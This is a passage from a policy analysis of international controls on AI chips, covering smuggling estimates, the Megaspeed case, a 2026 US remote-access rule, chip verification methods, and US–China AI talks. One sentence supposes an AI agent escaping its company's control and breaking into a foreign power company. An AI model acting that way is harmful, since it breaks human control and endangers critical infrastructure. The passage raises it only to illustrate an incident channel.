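**Agreement on the danger.** People could see what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but Zaidi and Dafoe think accidents involving advanced AI may seem too theoretical or fantastic to persuade governments in advance. They do see some advantages today, since the great powers know more about one another than they did in 1946 and their economic systems are less incompatible. A serious AI accident might also create more agreement. But the Baruch Plan failed less than 18 months after Hiroshima, when the danger of the bomb was clear,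 because each side feared the other having the bomb alone more than it feared the bomb itself.

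## Can breaches be detected and punished?

Officials checking an agreement on AI chips may need to know where the chips are, who is using them and what they are computing. For a supplier club, they mostly need to know where the chips are and who is using them, since Chinese firms can rent chips abroad. Under an access-for-standards agreement or a limits treaty, inspectors would also need to know what the chips are computing, because a developer could carry out a forbidden training run on legally bought chips in a declared data centre. In 2026, governments and companies have crude ways to check locations and users, but almost no way to check a computation without the chip owner's help.

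### Estimates of diverted chips

An early estimate of chip smuggling, by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), relied partly on advertisements. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. Listings that gave the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS considered these data patchy and probably unreliable. Its probabilistic model, which also drew on press reports, produced a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

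Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents for all AI chips smuggled to China through 2025. That would be about a third of China's total compute and 3 percent of the world's. Indictments and investigative reports alone pointed to nearly 300,000, but much smuggling goes undetected, so Epoch's 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Trade statistics can help investigators decide where to look for smuggling, but can't prove it. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. That gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but customs offices can also record the same cargo differently for innocent reasons.

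### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, grew out of a Chinese gaming business and became one of Nvidia's largest customers in Asia. Trade records cited in Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* show that it bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips and equipment in about three years. The New York Times put the figure at nearly $5 billion. It also reported that nearly $2 billion worth of the chips were in Malaysian and Indonesian data centres that appeared to serve customers in China remotely, according to IBTimes Australia's *How Megaspeed Allegedly Moved Nvidia Chips Through Singapore and Malaysia*.

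Many companies thought such rentals were legal at the time, but sending the chips on to China without a licence was illegal. A customs officer who confirmed that a chip was still in Malaysia would have known that it had not been sent on to China, but not who was renting it.

US officials began investigating the Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that they asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. The same month, American and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The US government confirmed all this in November 2026 but disclosed no charges. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it has cooperated with inspections.

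The New York Times reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" listing. Nvidia argues it had the Commerce Department's permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. If the report is right, officials noticed the problem early but the shipments continued. Two years have also passed without a public finding, which is a long time for AI chips because they lose much of their value as faster ones appear.

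Good records can help investigators trace chips. In a related case, Bloomberg traced 22 Dell servers containing H800 chips from Aperia, a Singapore cloud company, to a Chinese company in Shanghai, and checked their serial numbers with someone familiar with the original sale. Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility* adds that nobody has established how the servers got there, and that Aperia denies wrongdoing.

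### The US rule on remote access

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule that extends export controls to chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. It took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau, Russia or another country under a US arms embargo.

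National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP into a number of chips. An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre can provide up to 757 H100s without crossing the threshold. Press reports round this to 750. The limit for Nvidia's newer B300 is 222 chips.

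At 40 percent of peak speed, 757 H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take them more than ten years. The threshold therefore makes sense as a way to keep Chinese developers from training frontier models on rented chips, but it would be much too high to enforce MIRI's proposed training limit.

Capacity counts towards the threshold if it is in one data centre or in several that share workloads. The rule also covers a change of use after delivery. If a Thai operator bought chips for local customers and later rented 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer, the operator would need a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says operators already providing this much compute have 90 days to get a licence, which gives them until 17 February 2027. Recommendation systems for shops and social media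 are exempt if the operator files a report.

Suppliers have to check their customers' customers. A server maker must obtain the data centre's own screening records, including whether Chinese or other covered companies own or control any of the tenants. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt. It makes sense to put this work on suppliers, because BIS could never interview every tenant. But the checks mainly establish who is renting, so an approved tenant could train a dangerous model without breaking the rule.

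A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned recipients are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also describes a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

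BIS may have trouble defending the rule in court. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the agency previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and it lobbied for a Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing it needed new powers. It now says that a 2023 rule already covered data centres where a Chinese company was the main remote user, and it wants companies that broke this rule to report themselves. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports resistance from industry groups and from foreign governments wary of US authority over a transnational service. A law would make the rule safer from legal challenge but would not give BIS more inspectors.

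### Ways to check chips and their use

| Method | In use in 2026 | Only proposed | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Makers' sales and serial-number records; monthly reports to BIS on some shipments | A shared register that follows each chip until its owner scraps it | Who is buying compute, how much and when |
| Location checks | Nvidia software on more than 100,000 chips | A legal requirement for advanced chips sent abroad | Where data centres are, and perhaps how busy they are |
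| Declarations and inspections | Occasional visits by US officials and Nvidia | Compulsory declaration of all large clusters, with short-notice visits | Customer lists, layouts and security arrangements |
| Electricity and satellite evidence | Intelligence work and outside researchers' studies of large sites | Regular reports from power companies to an international body | The size of a site and when it is active |
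| Training records | Developers' own logs; notices to the EU about the largest models | Logs that inspectors can compare with the chips' activity | Training methods, data and possibly model weights |

**Chip registries.** The monthly reports under the new US rule are a small start toward a chip registry. They list the buyer, ultimate parent, destination, product, quantity and date for certain shipments to five countries, but Dutch and Japanese officials have no right to see them. The registry that Belfield proposes would also have to record resales and scrapped chips. Companies would worry that a leak could show a rival how much compute they would have next year. The agency could reduce that risk by letting an inspector look up one serial number at a time instead of browsing the whole registry.

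**Location checks.** The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location or inventory tracking for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reports that an industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software.

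EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the software uses data from the server and the delay in its communications. The delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the computer that queries it. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if a reply arrives one millisecond after the query was sent, the round trip is at most 200 kilometres and the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be congested.

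Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian city just across the strait. Limited coverage is a bigger weakness. The software is used on 100,000 chips, less than 2 percent of the number Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2026, and Nvidia has not announced when the new requirement will start. Foreign governments may also dislike an American company holding location data for the US government to audit. They would probably object less if the data went to an international agency.

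Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Inspectors could then check the declared imports against the chips installed. Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery, although TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply. Commercial chemical plants already accept international inspectors, so cloud companies could probably tolerate inspections limited to counting chips. Military data centres would be much harder to open to inspectors.

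Electricity use can help inspectors find large undeclared data centres, but it can't show whether the computers inside are training a model or running one. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and perhaps twice that with its share of the server, network and cooling. A site with 100,000 H100s therefore needs about 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a power company or from satellites that can photograph its substations and cooling equipment. The 758 chips that trigger the remote-access rule need only about one megawatt, as much as many ordinary buildings use. In May 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts, enough for about 7,000 H100s.

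**Training records.** The monitoring proposed by Scher and colleagues would first determine whether chips were running an existing model or training a new one. Inspectors could also roughly account for the computing done, much as nuclear inspectors account for plutonium. A data centre with 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could perform about 10^25 FLOP in 30 days, so the declared work should add up to about that much.

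But if the true utilization could be between 35 and 45 percent, the total is uncertain by about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP either way. A secret run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would fit inside that error. To find it, inspectors would need detailed logs and some proof that the logs matched what the chips did. Those logs would expose the developer's most valuable secrets, so an agreement most needs better technology for this check. Without it, inspectors could enforce a limit on the number of chips at a site more reliably than a limit on any single training run.

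### What 300 random checks can find

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of visiting every one. Suppose a registry lists 100,000 chips and 1 percent of them are missing. Each randomly chosen chip has a 99 percent chance of being in place, so the chance that 300 checks all find the chip in place is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent. Inspectors therefore have about a 95 percent chance of finding that at least one chip is missing. The result would be nearly the same if 1 percent of a million chips were missing, so a large agreement wouldn't need many more checks than a small one.

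| Share of registered chips missing | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | about 3,000 |
| 1% | 95% | about 300 |
| 3% | 99.99% | about 100 |

These figures assume that inspectors choose chips from the whole register, that the owner can't predict the choice, and that each check gives the right answer. Finding one missing chip doesn't prove diversion, since chips break and companies lose paperwork. Inspectors would then need to check many more chips at that site and ask for proof that the owner had scrapped the missing ones.

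Inspectors select chips from the register, so they cannot select chips that were never entered in it. If another 20,000 chips were missing from it, all 300 checks could succeed while a hidden data centre held enough compute for a frontier training run.

To find those chips, officials have to start with the number that TSMC and the packaging companies produce, which should equal the number registered plus the number scrapped or in transit. If factories ship 120,000 chips and owners register 100,000, officials know to look for the other 20,000. This comparison would work well for new chips, because so few companies make them. It would work badly for chips that smugglers moved before the registry began, which on Epoch's median estimate amount to 660,000 H100-equivalents. For those, Scher and colleagues would combine company records with intelligence work, electricity data, short-notice inspections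 and whistleblowers.

### Who judges a breach

National authorities make these decisions now. BIS decides whether to license a sale, and American prosecutors and courts handle smuggling cases. Prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations since Trump returned to office, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. A Californian accused of smuggling more than $300 million of Nvidia chips faces up to 20 years in prison.

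Other governments may not treat the same shipment as an offence. In the Aperia case, Singapore prosecutors charged the company's chief executive with defrauding server suppliers, which he denies. That charge is about what the suppliers were told, so it could fail even if the servers reached China. Matching export laws would let every member of a supplier club prosecute the diversion itself.

According to Business Today, the San Francisco Declaration commits its signatories to stronger safeguards against the illicit transfer of AI technology, but it appoints nobody to decide whether a government has kept that commitment. An independent panel could establish the facts even if governments kept the final decision on penalties. If the agreement treated a refusal to admit inspectors as a breach, the panel would not have to prove what happened inside a building it could not enter. The US rule similarly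 treats a data centre's failure to respond as evidence against the supplier.

### Whether suppliers would punish a friend

Suppliers can refuse a company new chips, spare parts and technical support, and the United States can put it on the Entity List. A country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions as well as Entity List designations under the November rule, The Vanguard USA reports. But most of these penalties would work slowly, since the country would keep the chips it already had.

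The rule, under which Singapore and the United Arab Emirates now need licences for advanced chips, offers some evidence that the United States will put pressure on friends. BIS (2026) dated its announcement 15 November, the same day that both countries signed the San Francisco Declaration. The measure is mild, though, because officials still consider each application and American-owned companies in Singapore are exempt, including many that would otherwise have lobbied against it.

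Cutting off a friendly country completely would be much harder. American firms would lose customers, and the host government might retaliate or buy from Huawei. The nuclear suppliers' exception for India shows how readily governments can bend a rule for a useful partner. Business Today reported that even President Trump's own commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, opposed a crackdown the president had ordered on suspected chip smugglers.

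Small penalties are therefore more believable than a total cutoff. If inspectors found that a Malaysian operator had moved 500 chips, suppliers could stop its next delivery. If the Malaysian government then refused to investigate, suppliers could suspend licences for other local operators but let hospitals and universities keep the chips they already had. Suppliers would have to agree in advance how long each suspension would last and what would end it. Otherwise an ally with influence in Washington could negotiate its way out of a penalty, and other countries would learn that penalties depended more on political ties than on compliance.

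## Does the regime need China as a member?

Suppliers can punish a Malaysian cloud company by holding back its next delivery of chips. They have much less to withhold from China, which already faces far stricter export controls. Suppliers cannot force the Chinese government to limit its own developers or admit inspectors, so both would require its agreement.

Whether the regime needs China as a member depends on its aim. Countries that want to keep China behind have to exclude it, because a member would expect access to the chips and tools. But to stop anyone from building dangerous AI, the regime must eventually bind China as well as the United States. A tenth of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies can already use could perform 10^26 FLOP in about ten days at 40 percent of peak speed. Tighter export controls would slow the growth of this stock, but the owners could go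 on using what they have.

The two aims also require governments to use the same control differently. They should keep it for good if they want China to stay behind, but be ready to lift it in return if they want China to accept limits.

### China's position

The Chinese government objects to chip clubs in principle. After Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration in November 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity. VOA reports that she also opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groups. China had taken the same position in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, where it claimed that every country has an equal right to develop AI and opposed using technological monopolies to disrupt the supply chain.

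In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed an alternative, a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. He presented it as a way to coordinate national rules and help poorer countries share in AI. His outline did not include inspections of data centres or limits on training. A year later, at the annual AI conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Those countries could support a Chinese-led body.

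The United States may be making that body more attractive. On 20 November 2026 Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he carried out that threat, countries that wanted American data centres would have more reason to accept a Chinese offer.

China also wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance. The General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025:

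- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who write yearly assessments but do not prescribe policy. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against.
- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies and researchers. The Assembly scheduled its first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

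Both bodies cover only non-military AI, and neither can inspect a data centre or stop a chip sale. The panel could still help a chip agreement, because governments disagree about how dangerous AI is and may trust a UN assessment more than an American one.

China's position serves its interests, since it is the main target of export controls and would prefer a forum without them. But many importing countries also complain about rules they did not help to write. Unlike a supplier club, an access-for-standards agreement could be consistent with China's stated principles if any country could join and the United States had to meet the same standards.

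### The US–China talks of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed at their May meeting in Beijing to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The first round took place shortly before their second summit, in Washington in September. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

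After the September summit, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and promised to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

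If an American company lost control of an AI agent that then broke into a Chinese power company, US officials could use the channel to explain the break-in before China treated it as an attack. Neither country would have to reveal much or give up any chips. But the channel was still not operating in mid-November, and VOA, citing Reuters, said the two governments were relying largely on direct contact between senior officials.

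US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more hopeful about the next summit, in Shenzhen. On 10 November he said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November. The official Chinese account, published by the state news agency Xinhua as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), differs from what American leaders said afterwards.

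| Subject | Trump and Bessent | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | The leaders agreed that humans must take part in military decisions involving AI | Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control |
| Safeguards | The leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", which Trump later called "joint guardrails" | Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against AI's security risks |
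| Chips | Limits on advanced chips and remote access will stay | No mention |

The two accounts are compatible, but the Chinese one is much weaker. It reports that Xi called for human control, but not that the leaders agreed on it, and it does not mention military decisions. The agreement it does report is to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability".

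American claims have gone further than Chinese ones before. After the May summit, the White House said in a fact sheet that the leaders had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearizing North Korea. Chinese statements affirmed neither, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026).

Bessent's description of the military agreement is ambiguous. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should start without a human. Under the second version, a general could approve an operation and leave AI to choose every target. Either version would go beyond the agreement Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

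The "minimum guardrails" for AI are best understood as a stated intention to negotiate. The phrase comes from an interview Trump gave NBC, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition", and on the same day said he opposed strong regulations that would suppress the technology. Xinhua's account does not contain the phrase. None of the four points in the declaration that Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued that day concerns AI. They cover UN reform, refined petroleum, officials' immunity and nuclear risks, according to HeadTopics' *Trump addresses Xi, Putin meeting after 'historic' trilateral summit* (2026).

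### Minerals and the trade truce

China can retaliate against chip controls with controls of its own. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals that go into powerful magnets, lasers and many other products. It also produces nearly all of the world's gallium, which is used in radio and power chips. Lithography machines contain rare-earth magnets, so a shortage could eventually delay production of the tools that a supplier club would withhold.

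In April 2025 the Chinese government began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. In October, ten days after the US rule on affiliates of listed Chinese companies, it announced much broader requirements. Some foreign-made goods would have needed a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value, in effect a Chinese version of the US foreign direct product rule. Officials would have reviewed uses in advanced chips case by case. Trump and Xi suspended both countries' new measures after meeting at the end of October.

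China can also put pressure on a single member of a club. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from the company's Chinese factory, and carmakers soon warned of shortages. The episode shows that China can disrupt industries abroad without using rare earths, even by withholding simple, cheap chips like Nexperia's.

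The truce has held so far. The Heritage Foundation (2026) found that neither country announced new tariffs or export controls at the May summit, though the White House raised concerns about rare earths. The truce now runs to 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). BigGo Finance reports that the leaders agreed in Shenzhen to maintain the truce but did not settle the dispute over rare earths.

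The timing is dangerous because Congress could pass the defence bill, with its new chip controls, shortly before the truce expires. Trump and Xi could extend the truce at the G20 summit in December, but Trump cannot promise what Congress will do.

Mineral controls, like chip controls, weaken over time, because each shortage gives other countries a reason to pay for mines and refineries outside China. But replacing Chinese refining would take years, so a supplier club would need stockpiles and a promise to share them with any member that China targeted.

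### Do controls make China readier to negotiate?

CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) says the Chinese government, facing economic problems at home, was trying in May to forestall new controls and buy time. If so, the United States could offer to hold off on new controls in exchange for something it wants. But China could use the time to become less dependent on foreign chips, and the offer would then be worth less.

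Asia Times describes a consensus in China that further curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Chinese commentators have an obvious reason to say this, since it discourages new controls, but Trump has made the same point. According to KJZZ, he said on 20 November that if the United States did not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves."

An example shows when controls could help. Suppose China values the compute it has under the controls at 1 and the compute it would have without them at 5. It loses 6 by accepting limits on its own training and gains 3 from the United States accepting the same limits.

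| American policy | China stays out | China accepts limits |
|---|---|---|
| No chip controls | 5 | 5 + 3 − 6 = 2 |
| Controls that end if China accepts limits | 1 | 5 + 3 − 6 = 2 |
| Controls that stay whatever China does | 1 | 1 + 3 − 6 = −2 |

China accepts limits only if doing so ends the controls and it believes they will not return. Accepting limits is worth 2 to China if the relief lasts and −2 if it does not, while staying out under the controls is worth 1. If China assigns probability p to lasting relief, accepting limits has an expected value of 4p − 2, which exceeds 1 only if p is above 75 percent. After the American reversals on the H20 and H200, Chinese negotiators might well assign a lower probability. As Chinese chips improve, the value of staying out will also rise, and once it passes 2, even a completely reliable promise of relief will not be enough.

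Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks the United States wants to manage AI risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. If he is right, China would be accepting limits while US export controls stayed in place, which is the worst result for China in the example. The AI Overwatch Act's ban on selling Blackwell-class chips would make it harder for the United States to offer relief from those controls.

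American controls have had mixed results with China so far. The affiliates rule of September 2025 led to retaliation and then a truce, but no Chinese concession on AI. In November 2026 the United States restricted remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen summit, and Xi still met Trump and talked about AI risks. This suggests that new controls need not end the talks, though China has not yet been asked for much in them.

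The best evidence that export controls help in bargaining with China would be a Chinese offer to make a major concession in return for lifting a particular control. For example, China might agree to let inspectors count the chips in its largest data centres if the United States allowed it to buy more memory. If China turned down a US offer to relax controls, they would have little bargaining value. China's reluctance to import H200s suggests this, although it might respond differently to an offer of better chips or chipmaking tools. It would also help to know whether Chinese spending on domestic chips falls when the United States relaxes its controls. If it does not, lifting them would do little to slow China's move towards self-sufficiency.

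### Three possible sequences

Supplier governments could make an agreement first and invite China later. They are few, most are American allies, and their controls could give China a reason to join. Some treaties have grown this way. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature. It joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991, after rich countries had agreed to pay poorer countries' costs of complying.

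AI is changing too quickly for a chip agreement to wait 24 years. It would also be hard for China to join a club that began by listing Chinese companies as its targets. The founders could make joining easier by publishing entry terms at the start, including the inspections China would have to accept and the chips it could then buy. They would also need to settle Taiwan's status. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose 2026 summit Xi hosted, offers a model, because China and Taiwan are both members, Taiwan under the name Chinese Taipei.

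The United States and China could instead agree first and bring in other countries afterwards. Most frontier developers are in these two countries, and each country most fears falling behind the other. Two governments can also negotiate faster than two hundred. The United States and the Soviet Union, though enemies, prepared the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty by submitting identical drafts in 1967. After the May summit, a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) called the long-term prospects for US–China cooperation on AI promising.

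Even if China signed, Chinese companies might not comply. Local officials often protect companies that bring investment and prestige. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, some local governments under-reported emissions until the central government sent its own inspectors. An AI agreement might likewise need inspectors from the central government as well as from abroad. China already accepts international inspections at some civilian nuclear sites, which negotiators could use as a precedent.

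The third option is to negotiate in a universal body from the start. The best argument for this is that any country with large data centres can undermine an agreement by renting chips to a developer that wants to avoid the rules. Governments that helped write those rules would be more willing to enforce them, and China already says it wants this kind of forum. But nearly 200 governments would probably agree only on something vague, and the United States opposes giving the UN authority over AI. A universal body is better suited to gathering evidence about the dangers than to negotiating the first limits on training.

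The US–China talks look like the best place to begin building a regime to prevent dangerous AI, because neither country would be willing to slow down if the other rejected the limits. The United States would still need its allies early on. It can offer China American chips on its own authority, but it cannot order the Netherlands to sell China a lithography machine. The Dutch and Japanese governments would also object if the United States traded away controls that had cost their companies sales. The United States would therefore have to agree on an offer with both governments before taking it to China.
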